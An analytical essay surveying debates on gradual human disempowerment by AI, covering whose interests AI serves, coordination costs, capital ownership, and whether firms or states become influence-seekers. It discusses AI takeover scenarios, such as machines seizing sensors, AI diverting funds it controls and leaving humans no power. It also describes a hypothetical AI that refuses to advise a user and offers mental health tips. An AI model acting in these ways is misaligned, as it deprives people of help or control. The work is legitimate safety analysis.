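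Christiano would expect an aligned AI to do much of this repair itself, for instance by recognising that its owners would object to a plan. In his view, a system that drifts whenever nobody is checking has the fault that alignment research is supposed to remove.

One commenter suggested that the two men had different kinds of check-in in mind. If one team can do a check-in within a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and institutions that reduce competitive pressure could keep it under control. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter pointed out that in Christiano's later story, people try constant vigilance and succeed only for a while, and machines finally seize the sensors.

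The disagreement also affects what new researchers should work on. Critch expected technology companies to keep paying for alignment because they want systems that do what they ask, so he wanted newcomers to study bargaining and cooperation among companies and countries that use AI. Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story try and fail to make their systems do what they want. He also doubted that commercial pressure would produce enough alignment, since people may be fairly happy with a misaligned system that keeps the board content and passes the best audits humans can follow.

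### Whose wishes the AI serves

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised the objection again in 2025 in response to "Gradual Disempowerment". He doubted that the failure the paper describes is plausible if developers solve individual alignment without substantial extra cost, and cited Kosoy and Christiano. He said he hadn't read the paper in detail, but Duvenaud called the objection obvious and said the paper had not directly addressed it.

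Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that companies, governments and other organisations mostly develop and deploy AI, not individuals. He argued that AI that serves these organisations faithfully could still disempower people, because the organisations serve people much less well than they seem to. He asked whether Greenblatt thought current AI systems were aligned to individual humans at all. His own impression was that they weren't, and that nobody was seriously trying to align them that way.

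Greenblatt agreed that aligning every AI to something like the mission of a non-profit would be dangerous. But he expected the people who run organisations to be too savvy to do this. Directors, shareholders and officials would be giving away the power they have now to a system loyal only to a mission. He thought they would keep explicit control and use AI to represent their own interests.

Duvenaud described how things might go wrong for a government without anyone intending to give up power. In his scenario, the government deploys a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some people want the AI's written principles to put world peace first, and others want them to put domestic interests first. The principles end up as a muddled mixture of the two, which factions keep competing to edit. Global cooperation is never worked out, and the AI ends up serving the growth of one power structure while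 everyone else is permanently marginalised. Greenblatt accepted that aligning AI to a target so badly at odds with humanity as a whole could be an existential problem.

The participants were therefore using one word for several kinds of AI.

| Participant | The AI in question | Could people still lose all control? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Serves its owner's interests even when nobody is checking | The competitive pressures Critch describes are too weak to cause it |
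| Critch | Follows its owner's instructions closely enough that the owner keeps using it | Yes, through many small concessions to competitors |
| Greenblatt | Represents a person and gives honest advice | Unlikely, because at least some people would keep power |
| Kulveit | Serves the organisation that deploys it | Yes, if the organisation stops serving people |

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson says that the most convincing versions of the thesis either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. This is partly a matter of definition. A firm in the production web is misaligned by Christiano's definition but only imperfectly aligned by Critch's. An AI that helps a minister rule without the public is loyal to the minister, so Davidson would count the result as a concentration of power.

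In a case outside both of Davidson's categories, each AI system would serve its own people well, but those people would all lose power anyway. This could happen if people ignored good advice, if they understood the danger but couldn't agree on how to stop it, or if keeping control made them too weak to compete.

### Asking the AI what will happen

Greenblatt's main safeguard is that before people adopt a new way of running a company or a government, they can ask their AI whether the change will leave them without power. If the answer is yes, they can choose something else. He found it hard to believe that very powerful people would fail to ask before their own organisations had deluded them.

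Krueger thought that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, stopping to ask would make an organisation too slow to compete. Greenblatt answered that he had never proposed human approval for every decision. He argued that AI could run the whole organisation while its owners still had time to ask now and then who would be in charge in ten years. This seems right, because an occasional question takes no longer when the business runs faster.

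Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, worried that people might not seek good advice from an AI or follow it. He proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences will not create it. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists, and they would all have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela. He either didn't ask or didn't listen, so it's unclear why an AI adviser would have changed anything. Likewise, people who want to keep a belief may avoid an AI that challenges it, or use one to find better excuses for it.

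Byrnes gives the example of the US officials who outlawed COVID tests early in the pandemic. If an official had asked an AI whether to outlaw testing, it would have answered that this was a terrible idea. But a low-ranking official would more likely have asked about the standard procedure, and a senior one would have asked how to avoid embarrassment. A truthful AI could have answered both questions well without preventing the ban.

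He then used this to dispute an inference he found in Christiano's argument, that if people end up miserable or dead although their AI could have helped them, the AI was misaligned. People want things that conflict. Someone may want to survive but also to avoid making trouble or questioning a cherished belief. No AI can satisfy all of those wishes, so one that follows them as well as possible may still leave its owner dead.

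A developer could build AI that puts survival ahead of comfort. Byrnes replied that the wisdom would then come from the developer. Such an AI would also change people by design, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they remain in control. Unwise people would still decide which AI to build and use.

His examples explain bad policy better than they explain a permanent loss of power. US officials lifted the restrictions on testing within weeks, and Chávez kept the presidency until he died. Greenblatt's argument requires only that people listen when their own power is at stake. A president who ignores advice about inflation may still listen to a warning that the army will stop obeying him.

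Kulveit raised a separate problem, that the AI might be unwilling to help. He imagined an AI telling a person who asks for advice that people are losing power and that the remedy is a massive reform of government. The AI then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and many government-aligned overseers supervise it. It offers some mental health tips instead. This AI is honest about the danger but not loyal to the person asking, so it lacks the individual alignment that Greenblatt assumed. If companies mostly build AI of this kind, its advice will protect ordinary people less than it protects the officials who set the restrictions.

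A loyal AI might also fail to recognise the danger. One commenter, setting out what they took to be Kulveit's view, suggested that commercial incentives could produce AI that is superhuman at most tasks but poor at recognising slow, society-wide harms. Such systems might seem perfectly aligned while having faults that appear only over long periods.

In 2021 a commenter adapted Critch's story of accidental war to make a similar point. Leaders hand military decisions to mostly loyal AI, wrongly believing that it is as competent at deterrence as at other tasks, and the AI recommends automatic retaliation in good faith. Shulman replied that AI capable enough for leaders to give it this role should also be able to forecast the risk and warn them. The commenter thought leaders might deploy the AI before testing that ability, especially if a rival was about to do the same.

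Duvenaud expects people to notice that AI advisers are biased but rely on them anyway, much as they rely on Wikipedia for politicised topics, because most of them have nothing better. A biased adviser could still warn people in time. But if many advisers missed the same problem, asking a second one would help very little.

### The price of coordination

Even owners who receive a clear warning may be unable to act on it alone. Duvenaud conceded that AI loyal to each person might be enough to prevent the catastrophe, since it would look for ways out of such situations. He thought people may be fine if coordination is easy, but might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if it is hard.

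Duvenaud asked whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together, and said he wasn't certain of the answer. Suppose several small states are in an arms race and each has a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might race to make binding threats, each trying to commit first so that the others have to give way. A state with a weaker diplomat could refuse any complicated power-sharing deal, fearing it would eventually lose out.

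Kosoy had given a reason for optimism in the earlier thread. She agreed that AI systems loyal to different users could get stuck in a tragedy of the commons, in which each does what is best for its own user and all the users end up worse off. But she argued that people can ask loyal AI systems to design AI that cooperates better. An uncooperative system also has a reason to make itself cooperative if it assigns even a small chance to the others doing the same. She thought this might reduce the problem of cooperation to the problem of individual alignment, though she wanted more research before relying on it.

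Much depends on how many parties have to agree. Another commenter argued that people who ignore good advice lose some of their influence to people who follow it. If only 1% listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but it wouldn't disappear. Byrnes answered that this argument doesn't work for treaties. If half the decision-makers let their AI negotiate an end to a race and the other half refuse, the race continues. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of heeding the advice, independently of the others. The chance that all do is 81% for two parties and 12% for twenty.

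Shulman expected the number to be small. In 2021, out of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together accounted for more than $40 trillion and China for more than $14 trillion. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. Loyal advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else, so he expected the leaders to respond more as they have to the threat of nuclear war than as they have to climate change. He made an exception for a world in which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before they can be stopped.

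Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until people died out against their will. He saw at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. Shulman thought reasonably effective individual alignment would remove most of the risk.

The argument that people would coordinate to prevent a bad outcome is strongest for the most extreme one, because everyone involved would be trying to stay alive. It is weaker for gradual losses, because leaders may disagree about how much influence they are losing, and each may hope to be the one who gains.

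Duvenaud compared humanity's position to that of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but these advocates can't create wealth as freely as other humans, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it, and eventually even monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then go broke paying rent. The comparison shows that loyal representatives may not be enough. However, the monkeys lose to humans who don't work for any monkey. The equivalent in an AI economy would be systems that serve no person, or that serve organisations that have stopped caring about people. The story therefore again relies on something beyond loyal AI and costly bargaining.

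### What it costs to stay in charge

The remaining question is whether people who insist on keeping control would fall behind. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny if alignment itself was cheap. In his example, the world saves 99% of its income and one person saves only 95%, spending the rest on living well. He estimated that this person's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the loss is even smaller, about 31%:

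1 − 10,000^(−0.04/0.99) ≈ 0.31

After that much growth, the person would be thousands of times richer than before.

Critch suggested that people who care only about power might have another advantage. Drawing on Wei Dai, he said that groups whose members all want the same simple thing may cooperate more easily than groups with varied human values. Production-minded parts of rival societies could then work together and overwhelm those societies. Christiano asked for an example and argued that an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose business, so selection should work against it. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited. But firms that serve people could make the same deal, so the example doesn't show why production-minded firms would be better at it.

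In a simple model Krueger offered in 2025, two teams of people and AI compete, and only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, but with a guarantee that its humans will stay in charge. Krueger predicted that Team A would survive but that its humans would lose control.

Greenblatt questioned why only one team should survive, and why the condition should be much of a disadvantage. He argued that if alignment is solved, Team B's AI can compete just as hard as Team A's and let its humans decide later how to use what it wins. Keeping people alive in the meantime would be cheap. He estimated that feeding everyone currently costs around 1% of the world's output, a share that would shrink as the economy grew. A commenter objected that investors would prefer a firm that spends its whole payroll on AI to one that also pays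 a human. Greenblatt accepted that everyone might quickly lose their jobs, but he thought the question was who would get to spend the profits.

He also worked out a case in which alignment is not solved. Suppose Team B's lead over Team A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. Team B stops for one month to work on safety, which gives it a 50% chance of success. It still finishes before Team A only if it started more than a month ahead, so its chance of winning with AI it controls is

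2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Without the delay and the risk of failure, the chance would be 1/2. Caution therefore puts Team B at a large disadvantage here, but only once. Greenblatt thought this was his main disagreement with Krueger, who seemed to expect the disadvantage to continue indefinitely.

If a one-off safety effort uses up 10% of Team B's resources and both teams then grow equally fast, Team B stays at 90% of Team A's size. But if caution shrinks Team B by 1% relative to Team A every month, Team B is half Team A's size in less than six years and a tenth in about nineteen.

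Krueger expected that even with obedient AI, high-quality assurance, meaning good evidence that a system really is aligned, would remain extremely costly. An aligned AI might tell its owner that it can build a successor that would win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner might accept. If owners accept ten such gambles in a row, the chance that the last system is still aligned is about 35%.

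This is the most convincing route from obedient AI to a loss of control, because it doesn't require foolish owners or dishonest advisers. Each owner gets an accurate warning and takes the risk because a rival might take it first. But every system does what its owner asks only until control passes to a misaligned successor, so the story still depends on misaligned AI.

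## Would all people lose power, or only most?

Most people could lose their influence over the future while a few owners and officials kept theirs. Davidson thinks the structural story usually ends this way if AI systems obey their owners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he accepts that wages will vanish, but points out that people will still earn income from the capital they own. If nobody pays AI systems for their work, all the income from it goes to their human owners. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies also have strong reasons to stay in control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it.

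Davidson suggests that, in the worst case, these leaders could retreat to a bunker or have their brains scanned while their AI delegates fought a fierce economic or military contest. Afterwards, the leaders would control whatever the delegates had won. Greenblatt made a similar point about companies, where AI can make all the decisions without keeping the gains.

Davidson guessed that total disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The guess comes from rough notes, and he didn't say whether he was comparing it with each of those outcomes or with the two combined. If extreme concentration had a 20% chance, a tenth of that would be 2%, which is a lot for a permanent loss of everyone's power.

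Davidson doesn't think concentrating power requires a coup. The elite could leave markets and cultural change alone, and everyone without capital or high office would lose power in the process. Ordinary automation may therefore be enough to take power from most people. Taking it from the elite is the fourth job that influence-seeking AI might do, and Davidson's critics have to explain how the elite could lose power without such AI.

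### Three senses of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that somebody has illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole no longer influences how civilisation develops. Rule by a single human dictator wouldn't disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still make the decisions.

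Bales wrote about AI systems that seize power, but his terms also help sort the possible endings of slow-failure stories. In the table, people count as dominated if somebody could use such power over them, even if nobody does.

| Ending | Most people dominated? | Most people incapacitated? | Humanity disenfranchised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few owners rule and support everyone else | Yes | No | No |
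| A few owners rule and let everyone else starve | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems rule and people live well | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems rule and take the land and energy people need | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A slow AI catastrophe could take power from everyone, or from everyone except a few owners. The second outcome could be just as bad for most people alive, because people who starve under a few owners are no better off than people who starve under machines. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

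Supporting everyone would be cheap for the winners. Suppose American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gifts came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. If the economy doubled every three months, that would take four years.

One commenter on Davidson's notes doubted that the rich would keep paying, because some might prefer to spend the resources on a new race of AI systems that simulate the best of humanity. If a government paid every human an income and let everyone reproduce freely, people could also exploit this by creating "spam humans", such as frozen embryos legally attached to AI brains. Davidson replied that it would be very cheap to support everyone now alive while limiting reproduction to eight children per person, with stricter limits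 later. He is probably right about the cost, but most people would still depend on the owners' goodwill.

### Where the lost wages go

Income in the US is already moving from work to capital. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production in the country. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

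The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, but its figure is higher and comes from a different series. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* that this series starts in 1947 and measures pay as a share of what nonfarm businesses produce. The two figures use different denominators, so they don't show a three-point fall in a single quarter.

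Other people are receiving the money that workers no longer get. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* reports that more of the economy's gains are going to corporations and investors. Corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The half of national income that isn't employees' pay includes profit, but also depreciation, some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed.

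AI may have had little to do with this so far. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who says the productivity gains to date predate AI. The figures fit the first step of Davidson's story, in which income moves from workers to owners. But workers still receive about half of the economy's income, so the figures aren't evidence of what would happen if they received almost nothing.

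### Whether owners would keep their share

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that full automation would freeze the distribution of wealth. Under this argument, nobody could get rich any more by working or founding a company, and everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, so whoever was rich at the start would stay rich.

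In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect inequality to keep growing, partly because ordinary savers can't buy the best investments. When they wrote, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, but an American with a retirement account couldn't use it to do the same. If the rich also gain more control over what their heirs do with the money, or never die, the shocks that used to break up great fortunes may stop. Trammell and Patel think a steep worldwide tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

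In both arguments, the future belongs to some subset of people. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues instead in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that humans as a group would lose their share. Like Duvenaud, he compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which became a minor force over one or two hundred years of industrialisation, in many countries without violence.

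Millidge gives several reasons. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and much of the growth came from new firms that needed only a small loan and then expanded out of their own profits. A landowner who wanted a share of all this growth therefore had no way to buy it. Landowners knew what a field would yield, but only the industrialist knew what a factory would make there, so landowners couldn't charge the full value of a site and some of that value always went to newcomers. Even when an outsider owns part of a company, its managers know far more about the business and have much more control over it.

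According to Millidge, even a leak of 1% would steadily dilute the original owners. How much this matters depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose people start with almost everything and all assets earn the same return, but a fraction λ of the return on human-held assets leaks to AI systems, which keep it. Once the economy has grown *X*-fold, the human share is

*X*^(−λ)

| Fraction that leaks | Human share after 1,000-fold growth | Human share after 1,000,000-fold growth |
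|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 87% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

If 1% of new value leaked away from established owners, the economy would have to grow about 10^30-fold before people lost half of their share, so a leak that small is nearly harmless. But Millidge thinks established owners today probably keep less than half of the new value, which would be an enormous leak.

In the historical examples in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, power always passed to other people, such as industrialists and start-up founders. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied that the aristocracy was never a class with a single coherent interest. The commenter also thought that a peaceful decline in the human share would be much less troubling if AI systems deserve control over the future in the way that human children do. That argument doesn't make the decline any less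 likely.

Kulveit relied on Millidge's essay in his answer to Davidson, who replied that people would have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that most people in the US and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Another commenter pointed out that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the rules would mostly benefit the few humans who are allowed to invest. He seems to have the stronger argument, because rules that keep out both ordinary savers and AI systems would concentrate wealth among those few people.

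### How AI could come to hold assets

AI systems can't dilute human owners unless they can hold assets themselves. The most direct route is a law that lets them own property and earn wages. Some people would welcome such a law. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful future in which humans and AI systems share power and both benefit, and illustrates it with Millidge's comparison to the aristocracy. Davidson can imagine people granting such rights out of sympathy, but sees no competitive pressure to do so, because an owner could compete just as well by telling an AI to make as much money as possible for him and never checking on it.

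Even AI systems with wages might not get rich. Davidson expects their pay to fall close to the cost of the computers they run on, because owners can quickly make more copies. An AI system that spends all its pay on those computers can't save. A critic replied that the same argument would imply that monkeys had nothing to fear from humans, because humans would breed until they had nothing to spare. The critic added that some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, and use the surplus to build a lasting advantage. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of the computers, though he thought they might come close.

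AI systems could also control money that legally belongs to someone else. The same critic noted that an AI-run organisation could make its own consumption hard to distinguish from investment. For example, a company's AI might buy more computers than the business needs because it wants them, and record them as a business expense. Davidson found this worrying because it would also avoid taxes on AI income.

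These routes differ in whether they depend on AI that seeks influence. A legislature can give property to systems that never sought it, but an AI that builds up funds in its owner's name and won't return them is seeking influence. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI that acts independently of people. He expects such AI to come from mistakes, hostile humans or a slow increase in autonomy, and eventually from selection among the systems that result.

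Suppose AI systems do acquire 1% of all assets by one of these routes, and their assets grow 2% a year faster than those of humans. The ratio of AI-held to human-held assets starts at 1 to 99, so the AI systems reach half after

ln(99) / ln(1.02) ≈ 232 years

AI systems need only about 48 years if their assets grow 10% faster than people's. Their assets can grow faster even if both sides earn the same return. If assets earn 5% a year and people spend two-fifths of that on living well, people's wealth grows by 3% a year, while the wealth of AI systems that save everything grows by 5%.

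Christiano has described a one-off version of this advantage. If AI systems hold 1% of resources and devote all of it to influencing the long-run future, while people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems' share of long-run influence is

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

That is nine times their share of resources, but it leaves people with the other 91%.

The same arithmetic applies among people. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all assets, a small group of people who also save everything owns another 1%, and everyone else spends more freely. The AI systems and the savers grow their wealth at the same rate, so each group eventually owns nearly half of everything. Humanity's share never falls below half, but almost all of it belongs to the savers. People therefore lose everything to faster-saving AI systems only if no human owner saves and invests as well as those systems do. People would also have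 232 years in which to pass a tax.

### Kings without power

A tax helps only if a government collects it and pays it out. Kulveit argues that people who live on investments or benefits depend more on the state to enforce their property rights, and that the state would no longer need their work or taxes. Davidson thought property already depended completely on the state. A co-author replied that a worker who is robbed of his savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This gives ordinary people good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that everyone would lose power, because officials who confiscated the property would become the powerful few.

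Kulveit's other example, like Duvenaud's figurehead kings, is meant to show that powerful people could lose power too. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the 13th century. At first the king had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. In the same way, people could own companies on paper and hold the highest offices while AI systems made every decision that mattered.

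A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power through a subtle process. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II, who also defied it, was replaced by a king who accepted much less power. In France, Louis XVI was executed too. After that, British kings gave up the rest of their power peacefully when Parliament asked for it. On this view, the equivalent for AI would be systems that take over some countries by force, after which other countries surrender without bloodshed, and this is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

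The same commenter saw some truth in a gentler explanation, that kings and aristocrats were sometimes sincerely persuaded to give up power by reading the best writers, most of whom were commoners. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire partly because nobody on its own side was as witty. AI systems that produce most of the world's culture might persuade people similarly. But the commenter doubted that the side with the most money would always win. If AI can make very engaging content cheaply, people who fund only 1% of it might still compete with those who fund the other 99%.

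The revolts considerably weaken Kulveit's comparison, because Parliament could threaten the king with an army. If AI systems threaten human rulers in the same way, influence-seekers are again doing the fourth job.

Kulveit also posed a dilemma about whom AI in government serves. If it serves the state in general, officials may end up approving decisions they don't make. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to resist. The dictatorship is an extreme case of the concentration of power Davidson predicts. If the AI serves the state, everyone loses power only if the state pursues something its officials don't want and they can't redirect its AI. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals.

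### Trading away later control

Leaders might also give up control knowingly. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a leader who agrees to be "rich and powerful for the next hundred years", and then an AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases. Each bargain would put pressure on other leaders, because anyone who hopes to hold power in a hundred years has to keep it until then.

Davidson asked why the leader wouldn't choose an AI that would keep representing his interests, and took the story to involve misalignment. The co-author denied this, and said that people might deliberately build power-seeking AI and hand it power even if they knew how to build something safer. Such a handover is the clearest way for all people to lose power without the agentic premise, which covers only influence that nobody meant an AI to have. In practice the difference may be small, because a leader who sells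 his domain to an AI may not mean it to take his neighbours' domains too. If it does, the premise applies.

The route also requires that nearly everyone with power accept such a bargain, or that those who accept it endanger the rest. Davidson described a trade that would endanger the rest, in which a group raises its relative status by 5% over twenty years in exchange for a 1% higher risk of catastrophe afterwards. If twenty groups each made this trade once every twenty years, the world would take on one such risk a year on average. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to about half after 69 trades, or about 70 years, even though each trade seems worthwhile to the group making it.

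Davidson doubted that most people would agree to this. He expected them to become more cautious once they could look forward to very long and comfortable lives. Longer lives would also make the hundred-year bargain less attractive, because a leader who expects to live for a thousand years would still be alive when the AI took over.

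## Can firms, states and markets be the influence-seekers?

Several structural stories end with an organisation that defends itself against people, such as Critch's well-defended factories or a state that no longer needs its citizens. An organisation like this could seek influence even if every AI system inside it obeyed orders. The agentic premise would then be false, because it is about AI systems, but the story would still contain an influence-seeker.

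From the start, Christiano's examples of influence-seeking patterns included companies obsessed with growth. He wrote that the reasoning behind such a pattern could occur inside one computer or in "a messy distributed way by a whole economy of interacting agents". But in 2021 he pressed Critch on how a distributed influence-seeker would come about.

### Wanting growth for its own sake

Critch argued that entities that use resources only to acquire more tend to outcompete entities that want other things, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano agreed that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal, but he argued that it rewards a firm for producing regardless of why it produces. A company that builds factories to pay its owners later does as well as one that builds them for no further purpose.

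Christiano saw two ways that something in the production web could come to value production for its own sake. Someone who wanted production only as a means might have delegated the work to an AI that valued it in itself, which is an ordinary alignment failure. Or a new agent might have formed across many firms, with aims that none of its parts had. He complained that Critch had neither described such an agent nor explained how it would arise.

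Critch's fullest answer was a story about two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a subculture emerges that puts efficient business first and builds fully automated companies. The change is too subtle to prompt the two cultures' leaders to meet and regulate it. By the time the other culture feels threatened, the first culture's leaders can no longer restrain the subculture, so the other culture lets a similar one grow. Members of these subcultures gain power until they too give up control deliberately or lose it through carelessness. Critch specified that the subcultures' technology is aligned with their members.

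Here the influence-seekers may be people, a possibility that Christiano's two explanations leave out. For most of the story, no AI needs aims of its own. But once the members of the subcultures lose control, something else has to keep expanding, and Critch doesn't say what it is.

### Leaders who serve their institutions

Kulveit thinks the distributed agents already exist. When Greenblatt argued that leaders would protect their own power, Kulveit replied that chief executives and prime ministers often serve institutional "superagents" rather than direct them. The leader gets some of the power, status and money, and in exchange "serves the local god". The bargaining is mostly unconscious, so the leader sincerely believes that what the institution needs is best. A minister who spends years defending her department's budget may be an example.

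Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, used this idea to argue that giving everyone a loyal AI wouldn't be enough. For illustration, he supposed that people have 60% of the agency in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%. If people get AI representatives, corporations and states will get them too, and can spend far more on them. Suppose AI makes each person twice as effective but makes corporations and states ten times as effective. People's share then falls to

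(60 × 2) / (60 × 2 + 20 × 10 + 20 × 10) ≈ 23%

even though everyone can do more than before.

Kulveit also expects organisations to benefit more from AI because human brains suit them badly. A corporation has to spread its thinking over many people, which loses information and slows decisions, and an outsider can sometimes outwit its best person. AI could remove both limits. He would bet that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you".

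This would explain why growth-obsessed companies might become much more dangerous after people have lived with them for centuries. At present their employees can resign, leak documents or refuse an order. But the calculation makes sense only if corporations and states have agency of their own. One commenter asked Kulveit why companies would end up acting in ways that are catastrophic for their shareholders, which is much the same question Christiano had asked Critch.

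### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit published a standard account of group agency in 2011. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises it, an agent needs representational states (beliefs about how things are), motivational states (desires about how things should be) and the capacity to act on them. List and Pettit think companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can all be agents.

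A group isn't an agent just because its members act together. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List says that workers don't form a group agent merely by striking, because the agency remains with each worker. But a group can be an agent even if its members disagree about what it should do.

A company might hold a view that its members don't. For example, suppose three directors have to decide whether an automated battery company should reinvest all its profits. They agree that it should do so only if its rivals are reinvesting all of theirs and new factories would pay for themselves.

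| Director | Are rivals reinvesting everything? | Would new factories pay? | Should the company reinvest everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The company needs a rule to settle this. If the directors vote on the two conditions and let the conclusion follow, the company reinvests everything even though two of the three directors oppose doing so. Philosophers who believe in group agents say the company has then formed an attitude of its own.

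Companies and states can both meet List and Pettit's conditions. Companies have accounts, sales targets and the ability to sign contracts, while states have intelligence reports, official policies and armies. A market doesn't meet the conditions, because nothing in it represents a goal of the market as a whole, and it can't sign a contract or deploy an army. One might loosely say that it has beliefs, since its prices carry a lot of information about scarcity. The competitive pressure Critch describes can push agents in one direction without being an agent itself.

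### Which of them can evolve

Natural selection could also produce an influence-seeker, even if the group has no beliefs or desires. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation between individuals, retention (later versions resemble earlier ones, if only through imitation) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others).

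Hendrycks thinks AI agents easily meet all three conditions, and so do languages, legal systems, musical genres and car designs. He doesn't think all of these threaten humanity, because many evolving things either aren't agents (car designs, for example) or can't exist without people (political parties, for example). Companies are like political parties in this respect as long as they need human workers and managers, but full automation would remove that safeguard.

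| | Firms | States | The world market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group agent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Variation | Millions of firms with different methods and rules | About 200 states with different laws | There is only one |
| Retention | Firms keep their routines, and rivals copy successful ones | Laws and institutions persist, and other countries copy some of them | Its rules persist, but no other market inherits them |
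| Differential fitness | Firms often grow, fail or buy one another | States rarely disappear, though some gain power over others | It has no competitors |

Firms fit the conditions best. States also meet them, but states are few and change slowly, and Hendrycks stresses that selection depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. The world market is the environment in which selection happens. Regional markets with different rules could compete for investment, but the governments that write those rules would do most of the adapting.

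People disagree about how closely selection among firms resembles selection in nature. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, whatever they are made of. But Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents exert more control over it from above, and boards, investors and regulators try to direct companies. Hendrycks replies that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. On that view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

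Hendrycks seems right about the company boards in Critch's story, which stop meeting because their rivals' boards have. He is less convincing where a regulator can punish every firm in the industry for the same behaviour, because directors can then choose differently without losing ground to their rivals.

### Fast growers and influence-seekers

Competition can leave the fastest growers in charge without producing anything that seeks influence. Suppose 1,000 mining firms start at the same size. Ten of them grow by 10% a year because they happen to own better mines, and the rest grow by 3%. The ten firms will own half of everything after

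ln(99) / ln(1.10 / 1.03) ≈ 70 years

None of the ten firms has to aim to grow or copy another firm. They will stop growing when their mines run out.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar process, in which fully automated arrangements may win out because they are faster and more efficient. People may lose the dignity of work or control over their own lives, and market forces do little to prevent these losses because they aren't economic. Each handover to automation can look reasonable and remain well controlled. In this account, people lose influence without anything trying to take it from them.

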